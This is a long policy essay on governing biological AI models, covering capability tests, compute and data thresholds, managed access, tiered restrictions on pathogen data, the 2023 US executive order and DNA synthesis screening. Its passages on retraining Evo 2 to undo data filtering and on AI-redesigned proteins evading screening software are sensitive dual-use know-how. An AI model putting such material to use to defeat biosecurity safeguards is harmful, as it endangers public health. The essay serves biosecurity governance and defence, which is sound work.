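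For example, the DURC policies cover experiments that weaken immunity or a vaccine's protection against an agent. The corresponding AI capability is predicting which changes to a virus would help it avoid the immune system. Evaluators could not safely check these predictions by making the altered virus, so they would test the model on a substitute, perhaps a harmless protein that laboratories have already studied in many variants. The model would rank the variants, and the evaluators would compare its ranking with the laboratory results. Officials would decide before the test what score should cause concern and what would follow, such as restricted access or a government assessment of risks and benefits. The developers of Evo 2, the successor to Evo, ran a related biosecurity evaluation using an adapted version of ProteinGym, a public set of such comparisons. According to Pannu and colleagues,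 immune evasion was the only capability on their list that researchers had fully achieved and validated by 2025.

For robotic systems, Bloomfield and colleagues suggested a different proxy test of whether the systems could make a harmless pathogen from scratch without human help. The threshold might be the percentage of steps the AI automated.

Good substitutes are hard to find, and the US government has asked researchers to develop them. Most existing tests were made for language models and consist of questions, which a model that produces only protein sequences cannot answer. Sebastian Rivera of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) observed in *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) that scores like those on ProteinGym measure how well a model predicts but are difficult to translate into a level of risk. He wanted tests of how much a model would help a non-expert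 design something hazardous.

The conversion also leaves out the researcher's purpose. In the 2014 policy, an experiment that weakened a vaccine's protection did not count if it had a clinical or agricultural justification. A model can be used for either purpose. Moulange and Rose pointed out that a tool that can predict which mutations would improve a vaccine can very likely also predict which would help a virus escape it. A test for this capability will therefore flag some of the most useful models along with the most dangerous ones, and somebody must still weigh the benefits, as a DURC committee would.

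Pannu and colleagues tried to keep the number of flagged models small by starting with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic. They reasoned that a toxin, or a pathogen that doesn't spread between hosts, can harm many people but the harm eventually stops, while the harm from a transmissible pathogen may not. Their priority was narrower than that of the 2014 DURC policy, whose list included botulinum toxin.

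### Choosing which models to test

Testing every biological model would be wasteful, and Bloomfield and colleagues explicitly wanted to avoid controlling a large part of AI research. They proposed that a model qualify for testing if it used very large computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, and very large amounts of biological data. A model could also qualify with less computing power if it used especially sensitive data that are not widely available, such as new data connecting the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread. Regulators could adjust the definition later, and might need to add systems that run laboratory experiments on their own.

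The computing threshold would have covered almost no models. The example threshold of 10²⁶ operations was more than 700 times the 1.38 × 10²³ that Rivera gives for AlphaFold 3. In practice, most of the models covered would have been included under the data criterion.

Rivera opposed computing thresholds in general. RFdiffusion, which designs new proteins, took only 2.14 × 10²⁰ operations to train, well below the reporting threshold in the 2023 executive order, while AlphaFold 3 was above it. He thought designing new proteins could create more hazards than predicting the structure of existing ones. He also noted that GEMME, a small, simple model, ranked tenth out of 72 on the ProteinGym benchmark, ahead of some much larger models.

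Rivera preferred thresholds based on capabilities, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would define with developers and biosecurity experts. Such thresholds are closer to the underlying concern, but a model's capabilities are unknown until it is tested, so an agency could not use them alone to decide which models to test. To address this, Rivera proposed bringing back project review. OSTP would write a narrow definition of in silico pathogen research and add it to the 2024 DURC policy, which offers only voluntary guidance on such work. For federally funded projects expected to produce a model with capabilities of concern, the institution would assess risks and benefits before the award, the researchers would follow a risk mitigation plan that includes cybersecurity, and the model would undergo testing before deployment. The Department of Commerce could require private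 developers to report on such models and submit them to CAISI for testing.

Rivera therefore combined the two approaches. His plan depends on developers to predict what their model will do, just as DURC review depends on virologists to report their own experiments.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who would assess them, and when | Voluntary or legal | What comes from DURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moulange and colleagues | Biological design tools; the class of concern still to be defined | Developers, outside experts or government, mostly before release | A mixture | A model for the definition; review of experiments that produce training data |
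| Crook, for the Federation of American Scientists | Those covered by the executive order or DURC | University committee, at each phase | Self-governance led by NIH | Researchers report their own work to a local committee |
| Moulange and Rose, in the same collection | AI tools trained on biological data | Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, before deployment | A government programme, with no duty on developers | Nothing explicit |
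| NSCEB staff | AI models for biology | Independent group under NIST; timing left open | Options for Congress | Nothing explicit |
| Hopkins and colleagues | Highly capable models that could add to pandemic risk | Developers test and an agency audits, before deployment; officials also review algorithms before work starts | Legal duty | Early review and clearly defined risks |
| Bloomfield and colleagues | Narrow class defined by computing power and data | Federal agency, before release | Legal duty, whatever the funding | Harmful outcomes, as a guide to testing |
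| Rivera | Those with defined capabilities of concern | Institution before the award; evaluators before deployment | Funding condition, with a separate duty for companies | Most of the procedure, including the risk mitigation plan |

These proposals are less independent than the number of organisations suggests. Jaspreet Pannu and Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins worked on the joint reply to the commission, the *Science* article and the 2025 paper on capabilities. Moulange, Alexanian and Samuel Curtis, who proposed a shared computing service, contributed to both the 2023 paper and the Federation's collection. The move towards testing finished models reflects the views of a fairly small group of specialists.

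### How large the risk is

When Moulange and colleagues wrote in 2023, there was no public record of anyone attempting to cause harm with a biological AI model, so the debate has been about possible future harm. The Nuclear Threat Initiative acknowledged that experts disagreed about the level of risk and which tools posed the most. The Federation of American Scientists found the same disagreement among participants in its own project.

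At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued, much as Lynda Stuart did to the National Academies, that a design on a computer is not itself a hazard. David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and the geneticist George Church wrote in *Science* in 2024 that the technology was vulnerable to misuse. Bloomfield and colleagues cited the article for the argument that controlling the step from design to physical material would be enough. In practice, such control mostly means synthesis screening, in which DNA suppliers check customers' orders.

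Bloomfield and colleagues supported screening but did not want to rely on it alone, because no country legally required it when they wrote and they thought a determined person could get round it. Rivera accepted that designs from current models needed a lot of laboratory testing, but expected them to need less fairly soon. He thought it was better to catch a dangerous design early than wait for somebody to build it.

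Bloomfield and colleagues accepted that the biological models of the time might not be able to contribute much to making a pandemic pathogen. Models lacked good data on what makes pathogens dangerous, and scientists had no automated way of producing such data at scale. Bloomfield's group expected better data and automated laboratories to remove these limits, and wanted a system in place before that happened. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies report, found that biological models still had limited accuracy in predicting how pathogens cause disease.

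Researchers have since used models trained on genomes to help generate new bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* reports that this raised concerns about similar work on small viruses with pandemic potential. The bacteriophage work weakens the argument that AI cannot help design a working virus, but it does not show that a model could make a virus more transmissible, which is one of the tasks Bloomfield and colleagues thought models might struggle with while good data were lacking.

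The groups also had to decide whom they were trying to stop. Moulange and colleagues expected misuse to come first from well-resourced, technically competent people, such as those in state weapons programmes or existing research facilities. Controls on released models would do little to stop such people if they can train a tool like RoseTTAFold for $10,000. The case for testing and restricting models becomes stronger if the tools become easier for less skilled people to use, as Moulange and colleagues also expected.

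### What controls would cost open science

Testing a model takes developers some time, but they object more to the managed access that an agency could require afterwards. Under this arrangement, users usually send requests to a model on the developer's server and never receive the weights. The developer can monitor requests and block suspicious users, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model.

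Google DeepMind published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without its code. Users could make only ten submissions a day and model only a fixed set of small molecules. Researchers complained in an open letter that even the peer reviewers had been unable to see the code, so nobody could properly check the claims. Others may spend time and money rebuilding the model, as researchers had already done with AlphaFold 2.

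Rivera described further drawbacks of managed access. Scientists often improve a model by training it on data from their own field, which they cannot do without the weights. Most academic groups also cannot pay for servers and staff to maintain them, and are not equipped to decide which applicants are trustworthy. A researcher at a little-known institution might be denied access. He concluded that managed access was not the right control for biological models at the time, especially because there was no agreement on which capabilities to worry about. He accepted that new models might need it in the near to medium term.

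Rivera's opponents wanted only limited restrictions. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted officials to start from a presumption of openness and restrict a model only on the basis of test results. Hopkins and colleagues asked funders and developers to reconsider open-source norms for tools with particular high-risk capabilities, and expected the vast majority of AI work in biology to continue unobstructed. The two sides disagreed about what to do before reliable tests exist. Rivera would leave the models open while experts work out the threats. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted the evaluation system set up immediately, although they too expected current models to pass.

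Both sides could support a public hosting service, because it would remove much of the cost to universities. Curtis, of the think tank The Future Society, proposed that the US government pay for one and open it to researchers abroad, since the consortium behind the Rosetta protein software has research groups on five continents. Rivera suggested hosting it at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, which already have powerful computers and experience protecting classified research. He also wanted different levels of access for different users, modelled on an NIH programme for genetic and medical data that trains and screens researchers once instead of for every project.

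### What developers and governments took up

Developers first adopted pre-release testing as a voluntary commitment. In March 2024, protein designers launched a statement called Responsible AI x Biodesign, which had 186 signatories by April 2025. The signatories promised to develop ways of evaluating dangerous capabilities, evaluate their systems before release, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. Moulange and colleagues had listed voluntary commitments among their 25 measures, but the designers were already working on their own guidelines. Pannu and colleagues noted that the signatories had not defined the dangerous capabilities or discussed standards for testing them, and said they knew of no published outside biosecurity assessment of a model trained on biological sequences or structures.

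The US government acted on some of these proposals, but mostly without creating lasting obligations. The Biden administration's 2023 order required reports on large biological models, and the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. The 2024 DURC policy encouraged but did not require institutions to oversee some computational models. Institutes in the United States and Britain were developing tests of AI models for biological risks, though neither government had published a standard method when Pannu and colleagues wrote. In September 2025, Rivera was still recommending that CAISI decide which capabilities of biological models should cause concern.

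The NSCEB's staff had considered a small assessment group, but its final report, according to Rivera, recommended a single biosecurity body within the executive branch. He thought such a body could also determine what threats biological models pose. The 2024 joint reply cited the NTI report when it urged the United States to take part in an international forum on AI and biology.

The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office powers over the most capable general-purpose models, but Pannu and colleagues pointed out that the Act excludes models used exclusively for scientific research. This would exclude many biological AI models.

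As of October 2026, the United States does not appear to have the legal duty central to the *Science* proposal. The Belfer Center describes safeguards on the most advanced AI models as mostly voluntary, and the companies that build those models have far more money and staff for testing than a university laboratory that designs proteins.

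## The 2026 proposal to restrict pathogen data for AI training

Many academics object to managed access for finished models because it would require them to stop publishing weights. By 2026, some of the scientists who had wanted government testing of biological models were also looking for a control that would not restrict most open models. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published in *Science* that February, proposed that governments control access to the data that could teach a model about dangerous viruses. Doni Bloomfield, a law professor at Fordham University, and Jaspreet (Jassi) Pannu of Johns Hopkins wrote it with colleagues, and both had worked on the 2024 *Science* article. Its central claim, as quoted by Newsmax, was that limiting access to "a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data" may reduce misuse without substantially hampering science.

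Pannu explained the choice when she was interviewed for *Bioinfohazards*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. She thought security rules for models would be very hard to introduce because academics constantly adapt each other's open models. But data on how viruses behave takes laboratories, money and expertise to produce, so relatively few people control it at first.

Press reports that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework took that figure from an earlier document. In February 2025, scientists met in California for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, which had led to the first safety guidelines for genetic engineering. According to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*, the participants then wrote 27 statements, each of which needed the support of at least 10% of attendees.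 In her testimony to a House subcommittee, *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, Pannu (2025) said that over 100 researchers had endorsed the statement on AI. That statement suggested tiers of access, but the five levels in the *Science* article came later, so the researchers had supported the general idea of data controls and not this particular scheme.

### Five levels of data

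A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the scheme in more detail. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | People with an account, whose activity the provider logs |
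| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | People whose identity the provider has verified |
| BDL-3 | What makes viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, cause severe disease or resist immunity and treatment | People with approval for a stated use |
| BDL-4 | Which changes make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than known natural strains | People who have passed advance screening |

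The levels depend heavily on whether the data are sequences or functional data. A sequence records a virus's genetic code, while functional data link differences in that code to what the virus does. Bloomfield and colleagues put sequences alone at BDL-1 and most functional data higher, because they expect functional data to contribute more to dangerous capabilities.

Pannu guessed that about 99% of biological data would stay at BDL-0 and that the top two levels would affect perhaps dozens of laboratories or fewer. She had no figures to base this on because nobody comprehensively tracks these datasets. BDL-1 is also broader than "narrow band" suggests. A laboratory that sequenced a new wheat virus would have to share the result through a system that identifies its users, even though the virus poses no danger to people.

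The rules would cover only newly created data. Governments would also lift them for any pathogen that was causing a significant outbreak.

### From the laboratory to an approved user

Under the companion paper's scheme, a virologist planning to measure how mutations help a human respiratory virus escape antibodies would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would check her classification by a guaranteed deadline, and she could appeal to an independent body. A new national Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, would review the most worrying types of experiment. The Board would also write the classification rules, specifying which virus families, properties and quantities of data belong at each level.

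This procedure resembles DURC review, except that the committee would decide only how she must protect the results and could not ask her to change the experiment.

Her data would probably be BDL-3, so she would put it in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where approved researchers run their code on the data without taking a copy. A vaccine group elsewhere could apply to use the data for a stated purpose, train a model inside the system, and take out results that passed a safety check. If the data were highly hazardous, the group could not take out the model's weights. Pannu wanted universities or large research collaborations to run these systems to government standards, because researchers had disliked some government-run systems.

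### What the plan takes from earlier rules

Most of the access system comes from health privacy. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, names two of the precedents in the *Science* article: All of Us, an NIH health research programme, and OpenSAFELY, which lets researchers analyse patient records in England without seeing them. Bloomfield and colleagues included deadlines and an appeal in their plan because NIH's committees for genetic data can take months to answer a request, and scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions that they had little way to appeal.

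The comparison with privacy is imperfect. A hospital can remove names from patient records and keep most of their scientific value, but attackers and vaccine designers often need the same pathogen data. The system therefore has to rely much more on checking users and their purposes.

The levels are named after biosafety levels, the scale of precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Bloomfield and colleagues borrowed the idea of rising precautions but said the two scales were otherwise unrelated, so BDL-3 data need not come from a biosafety level 3 laboratory.

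Most of the harms on the list come from DURC. Levels 2 to 4 include six of the seven effects in the 2014 policy, all except the re-creation of an extinct agent. Bloomfield and colleagues wanted changes from DURC, including rules that bind private companies as well as grant holders and an overseer that does not also fund the research. They also criticised DURC for asking scientists whether they can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious, because the answer depends too much on personal judgement. Yet their own definitions use almost the same words, covering data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model some dangerous property. The system could not be more consistent than DURC until the Board replaced this phrase with precise rules.

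### Leaving virus data out

Some developers already leave certain viral data out of training, and the argument for controlling data starts from this practice. EvolutionaryScale excluded viral proteins from the training data for ESM3, a protein design model. The developers of Evo 2 excluded viruses that infect complex organisms, as they had for the first Evo. Biological models cannot judge a user's intent or refuse a request, as *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out, so developers have few other safeguards to build into a model they plan to publish.

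The omissions did reduce what the models could do. EvolutionaryScale had also trained a version of ESM3 with the virus data, and the filtered version did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, said its performance on some virus tasks was effectively random, but this is weaker evidence because the team had no unfiltered version for comparison. Britain's AI Security Institute later tested protein models. Its *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes filtering as "effective and selective", meaning that it weakened the targeted abilities while leaving others mostly intact.

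Developers decide for themselves which data to leave out of training. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that developers had no expert-backed guidance on which data posed meaningful risks and had to make their best guess. An official classification of the data would help them even if governments never restricted access to any of it.

Functional data may matter less than the levels imply. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledged that several models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will grow and spread. If larger models can work out function from enough sequences, the most dangerous abilities could come from data at BDL-1, where controls are light. They described the levels as hypotheses that need testing and said the scheme would then need revision.

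### Adding the data back

As with the first Evo, other people soon undid the omission. Rice University reports that within a month of Evo 2's publication, a user had trained it on the missing pathogen data and posted the new version on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors did a similar experiment, training Evo 2 further on viruses that infect humans. It then predicted unfamiliar sequences from such viruses more accurately and was better at identifying variants of the Covid-19 virus that escape immunity.

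AISI also found that further training can undo filtering, although this often takes much more computing power than undoing safeguards that developers add after the main training. This step of the argument is therefore well supported, since the experiments show that later users can undo a developer's decision to omit data. They do not show that anyone could use the retrained models to make a working human virus.

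### Data that is already public

Bloomfield and colleagues concluded that governments should control the data, because computing power and code are widely available. If attackers cannot obtain the data for further training, developers can publish their models with less worry.

The rules would not have covered the proposal's best example. The Evo 2 user added virus data that was already available, and the proposal does not restrict existing data. Someone could do the same after the rules took effect, and officials could do little to stop it because people have been downloading the files anonymously for years.

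The proposal therefore depends on future data being much more useful than existing data. Pannu called current biological datasets messy and mostly observational, and Bloomfield's group had already expected automated laboratories to produce better ones. A rule adopted now could cover the first large datasets of that kind. However, cheaper automated laboratories would also make it easier for a well-equipped attacker to produce similar data privately, which access rules would not prevent.

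Pannu was mainly concerned about terrorist groups and lone individuals, since a state would struggle to protect its own population from a pandemic it had started. She thought even minor barriers would make a difference to these groups and individuals, which is plausible for someone who relies on downloading other people's work. But she said that specialised biological models mostly help people who are already experts, and some experts could get approval or access through their employer. The companion paper's security measures, such as access logs and alerts for unusual downloads, partly address this risk.

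Combining datasets creates another gap. In a memo for the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, Judd (2026) warned that individually low-risk federal records could together reveal characteristics of a pathogen that no single repository discloses, and gave this as a reason to build tiered access into any combined federal system. A virologist classifying her own experiment could not easily foresee such combinations, so the Board would need to review collections as well as individual datasets.

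### Access for other countries

According to Newsmax, the *Science* article called for governments to ensure that biosecurity rules do not exclude researchers from less wealthy institutions or nations. The companion paper would partly address this by having Congress fund a shared platform so that small laboratories could comply, and usage fees could pay for its operation. But fees that are small for an American university could exclude a laboratory in a poorer country. Proposed security measures such as alerts for logins from unexpected countries and hardware keys, which someone must buy and deliver, could also disadvantage foreign researchers.

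Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) write in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* that a US rule would have considerable reach because American laboratories generate most of the data at the higher levels. Such a rule would also give American officials and institutions great influence over which foreign scientists can use that data. Bloomfield and colleagues accepted that the framework would work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopted similar rules. Otherwise, sensitive work could move to places without them.

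Pannu hoped for cooperation with China, which she thought had as much interest as the United States in preventing a pandemic. Poorer countries may need a different reason to join. The international system for monitoring influenza relies on national laboratories to send in sequences, and those laboratories may contribute less if they have to apply for access to data that other scientists derived from their samples.

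### Vaccines and outbreaks

The most serious objection is that the proposal could delay vaccine research, which could cause deaths. A University of Virginia academic who admires the proposal raised this objection in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Researchers openly shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how its spike protein binds to human cells, and the proposal could have placed their data at BDL-3 or BDL-4. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

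The exception for outbreaks is meant for this situation, but in January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread. An expert panel would have had to decide quickly, perhaps before its first meeting. The post therefore called for an exception that does not depend on slow deliberation. An exception tied to a pandemic declaration would have come too late.

The exception also seems not to cover research done before an outbreak. Pannu pointed out that vaccine designers knew to target the spike protein because of years of work on the SARS virus of the early 2000s. Similar research today could fall under BDL-3, and an exception for "pathogens causing" a current outbreak would not clearly cover data on their relatives. Approved vaccine groups could still use the data, and might find it more easily on one well-organised platform than in dozens of separate laboratories. Researchers who had not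 applied in advance would face delays, and many researchers were new to coronaviruses in early 2020.

For routine surveillance, the main burden would come from BDL-1. Creating an account takes little time, but the companion paper also proposes limits on how much data a user can download. Programmes that compare each new sample with a whole collection would need an exemption from those limits.

### Bills in Congress and other responses

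Before the article appeared, Pannu asked Congress to have OSTP turn data controls into a formal framework. In the March 2026 podcast interview, she still called them a new concept that she hoped policymakers would take up. Since then, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* has recommended that developers classify training data by risk and exclude restricted pathogen sequences. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) have also treated the governance of biological data as a separate part of preventing biological attacks in *Deterrence by Resilience*.

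The related bills in Congress mainly aim to make more data available. The Web of Biological Data Act would have the Secretary of Energy create a single point of entry to federal and other biological data, according to Ripon Advance's *Young unveils bipartisan Web of Biological Data Act*. In her testimony, Pannu supported legislation for such a system because it included tiers of access to prevent misuse. Senator Todd Young, who leads the Senate bill, emphasised American innovation and protecting the data from the Chinese Communist Party, a different aim from keeping it from terrorists. Another bill, described in NSCEB's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), would have NIST set standards to make data from qualifying federally funded research ready for AI training. Common standards could make data easier to label by risk, but they would also make any unrestricted pathogen data easier to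 train on.

Bloomfield and colleagues proposed that if Congress moved too slowly, NIH could write the first version of the rules and enforce them through its grants, as it did with early biosafety rules. NIH could do this sooner, but private companies without NIH funding would be exempt, which is the gap in DURC that the proposal was supposed to close.

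## The 2023 US executive order on AI and the outcome of its biosecurity tasks

The US government had begun work on some of these ideas more than two years before the data proposal appeared. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. He commissioned a study of AI and biosecurity that had to consider government-held pathogen data, and he told the Department of Commerce to collect reports on large models, including some trained on biological data. He also ordered new controls on the purchase of synthetic DNA because AI could substantially increase the risk of people misusing synthetic DNA and RNA, according to the order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

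Biden gave agencies five tasks relevant to whether universities should review AI projects as they review DURC, with deadlines counted from the day he signed the order. He did not ask universities to conduct such reviews.

| Task | Responsible agency | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect reports on the largest AI models | Commerce | 28 January 2024 | Collection began in early 2024; Trump revoked the order a year later |
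| Contract for a study of AI and biosecurity | Defense | 27 February 2024 for the contract | National Academies report, 2025 |
| Report on AI and weapons of mass destruction | Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 | Report, 2024 |
| Write a framework for screening DNA orders | OSTP | 27 April 2024 | Framework of 29 April 2024; new policy in November 2026 |
| Write guidance on testing powerful models | NIST | 26 July 2024 | Drafts in July 2024 and January 2025 |

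### Reports on the largest models

The reporting duty applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models that are trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across a wide range of contexts and perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples of such tasks: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and escaping human control through deception.

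The definition includes models that someone could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, a possibility later illustrated by the retraining of Evo. It also includes models with safeguards against misuse, so a company could not avoid being covered by training its chatbot to refuse dangerous requests.

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model depends on what the finished model can do, which nobody knows before testing it, so Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting. Until it did, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. CSET expected biological models to receive more oversight because their threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, though RoseTTAFold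 and RFdiffusion were both far below it.

The biological reporting threshold was also a poor match for the definition of a dual-use foundation model. A model trained only on protein sequences could exceed the threshold without meeting the definition, because it has not learned from broad data and does not work across a wide range of contexts.

A company above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, how it protected the training process and the model's weights from theft, and how the model performed in red-team tests. Until NIST issued guidance on red-team testing, the company had to report the results of any tests it had run for several dangers, including whether the model could help non-state groups seeking biological weapons. The reporting section did not require companies to get approval before training or releasing a model, and it did not create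 a committee to weigh risks against benefits.

The order's reporting requirement had a stronger legal basis than DURC policy, however. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Commerce could therefore demand reports from companies that had never taken a federal grant, the group that Grinbaum and Adomaitis thought DURC would miss. But the requirement may have missed universities. For model development it covered only "companies", while for computing clusters it also covered individuals and other organisations. On that wording, a university that trained a large biological model by itself might have had to report only its computers.

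Commerce began collecting information in early 2024 and proposed a permanent reporting rule that September. It had not finished the rule when Trump took office.

### Advice on which models to control

The Department of Homeland Security had the task closest to designing a review system. Its report to the president had to identify which types of AI model might present chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks to the United States, and recommend how to regulate or oversee their "training, deployment, publication, or use". The department could therefore have proposed checks at every stage that the biosecurity organisations were then debating, including reviewing a project before anyone trained a model.

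CSET pointed out that existing rules for dangerous pathogen research did not adequately define what level of risk should cause concern, so the experts advising the department had no settled standard to apply to AI.

The department warned in a 2024 report that AI could lower the barriers for attackers with different levels of skill. It also warned that wider use of AI, combined with known weaknesses in US biological and chemical security rules, could make dangerous research outcomes more likely, whether or not anyone intended them. The second warning supports repairing the rules on laboratory research at least as much as regulating models. No binding federal rule on training or publishing biological models followed.

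NIST published draft guidance for developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, in July 2024. It recommended that a developer estimate a planned model's dangerous abilities before building it, based on what similar existing models can do. The developer would then plan how to manage the risk, protect the weights from theft, test the model, and release it only once the remaining risk was acceptable. The sequence resembles a DURC review, but the developer would carry out every step, with no committee or funding agency to disagree with the result. A second draft in January 2025 added detail on chemical and biological misuse, and following either draft was voluntary.

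NIST's definition and most of its advice did not suit small models that design proteins. In October 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had set up after the order, asked for public comments on AI models for chemistry and biology. The request covered tools that analyse, predict or generate chemical or biological sequences, structures and functions, including protein design models and automated laboratories. The institute cited the DURC policy but asked mostly about testing, including whether methods made for language models would work on these tools, how evaluators should handle a tool with a legitimate purpose that can also produce harmful designs, and which safeguards would reduce misuse. The request imposed no duties, and Trump revoked the order about seven weeks after the comment period closed.

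### What the National Academies found in 2025

The study that Biden commissioned was published as *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The expert committee focused on AI tools trained on biological data and asked how much they add to what an attacker could do without them, a difference it called "ΔAI". Grinbaum and Adomaitis's rewritten categories do not include this comparison.

The committee looked at three harmful uses, in order of difficulty, and reached a different answer for each:

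- **Designing toxins and other single molecules.** Existing tools could already do this. The committee expected the harm to stay local, because a toxin does not spread from person to person.
- **Making an existing pathogen more virulent.** Existing tools might be able to model a few specific features linked to virulence. They lacked enough data, and could not easily model how many genes and proteins interact or how evolution acts on the result.
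- **Designing a new virus from nothing.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no dataset that could train one.

The committee based its last finding on the tools available at the time, and that finding has become outdated faster than the others. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which AI designed 16 working bacteriophages, according to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

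Like Lynda Stuart, the committee thought that a design became dangerous only once somebody made it, and this argument has held up better. The committee found that AI helped most with ideas and designs, and did not necessarily make an organism easier to build. It contrasted this with deepfakes and misinformation, which can do harm as soon as a computer produces them. On this view, a biological AI model is less directly dangerous than a language model that writes propaganda, though governments have tended to treat the biological model as more dangerous.

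The committee recognised the purchase of DNA as an important checkpoint, but found that existing AI tools could design toxins that might get past the screening. The checkpoint was therefore least reliable for the one harmful use that AI could already manage. The committee called for more research on screening methods, including methods that use AI.

The main recommendation on oversight was an "if-then" strategy that the Department of Defense and the AI Safety Institute would run. Officials would decide in advance which developments should trigger a closer look. For example, if scientists established clear links between viral sequences and virulence, officials would evaluate whether AI models could predict or design virulence. If a model could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate, officials would assess the risk of weapons development. The committee thought data would provide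 the best early warning, since AlphaFold became possible only after scientists had collected about 200,000 protein structures in a public database.

The if-then strategy requires officials to monitor a whole field instead of single projects, but they don't have to guess today what models will be able to do in five years. It also leaves most current research alone, as the committee intended. The committee warned that confusing what a tool can do with what its users intend would hold back useful work. The strategy's weakness is that nothing happens unless an agency keeps monitoring the field and has the power to act when a threshold is crossed. The committee's recommendation covered only the monitoring.

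The committee's views on data are in tension with the 2026 proposal to restrict it. Like Bloomfield and colleagues, the committee thought that data would determine what biological models could do, but it recommended that federal agencies pay for more AI-ready biological data, make it public, and treat biological databases as strategic assets. It also wanted continued research on infectious agents and a partnership with industry, modelled on Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine programme, to develop medicines quickly in an emergency. It said a risk-benefit assessment "may be useful" where research data could also help an attacker. The two positions are compatible if the restricted data is as rare as Pannu believes, but the committee did not say which data, if any, it would restrict.

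### After the revocation

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. The effect on each task depended on how much the work still relied on the order. The Department of Homeland Security had already completed its report. The National Academies were already under contract and published their study that year. The AI Safety Institute became CAISI, with more emphasis on national security and competitiveness. The reporting requirement for large models lost its legal basis because the Commerce Department had not yet made it a regulation.

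The screening framework survived because funding agencies could apply it through their own grants. Of the biosecurity tasks, its outcome took the longest to settle.

### Screening DNA orders as a condition of funding

Biologists routinely order DNA from companies that make it to a requested sequence. Screening means the company compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks who the customer is, and decides whether to fill it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus chemically and private groups began working on ways to prevent it. The Department of Health and Human Services published voluntary guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. CSET found that most but not all suppliers had promised, through an industry body called the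 International Gene Synthesis Consortium, to screen orders.

Biden's order directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy to write a framework describing adequate screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. Within 180 days of the framework's publication, every agency that funds life-sciences research was to require its grant holders to buy these products only from suppliers that followed it. A supplier could show this with an attestation. The order did not force any company to screen, but one that refused would lose federally funded laboratories as customers.

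OSTP announced the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (White House, 2024) two days after the deadline. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) in an order, but could choose or write their own software. They could exempt sequences that matched a listed pathogen or toxin but posed no known risk. Suppliers could attest that they complied by using a government template form, which CDC handled. At universities, laboratory heads were responsible for compliance, as Rutgers told its researchers.

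The framework would become stricter on 13 October 2026, when the stretch of sequence that suppliers screen would fall from 200 nucleotides to 50. A shorter stretch makes it harder to hide a dangerous gene by ordering it in pieces, but it produces more accidental matches with harmless organisms. Suppliers would also have to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they do not resemble anything on a government list. This second change responds to AI, since a design tool can greatly alter a toxin's sequence while keeping its function.

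In an experiment reported in *Science* in October 2025, researchers used AI to redesign proteins and found, in computer tests, that some of the new sequences evaded DNA suppliers' screening software. They did not show that the redesigned proteins would be harmful. The screening companies had distributed fixes before the paper came out, so the episode is evidence that AI can defeat screening that isn't updated, and that suppliers can repair the software when somebody tests it.

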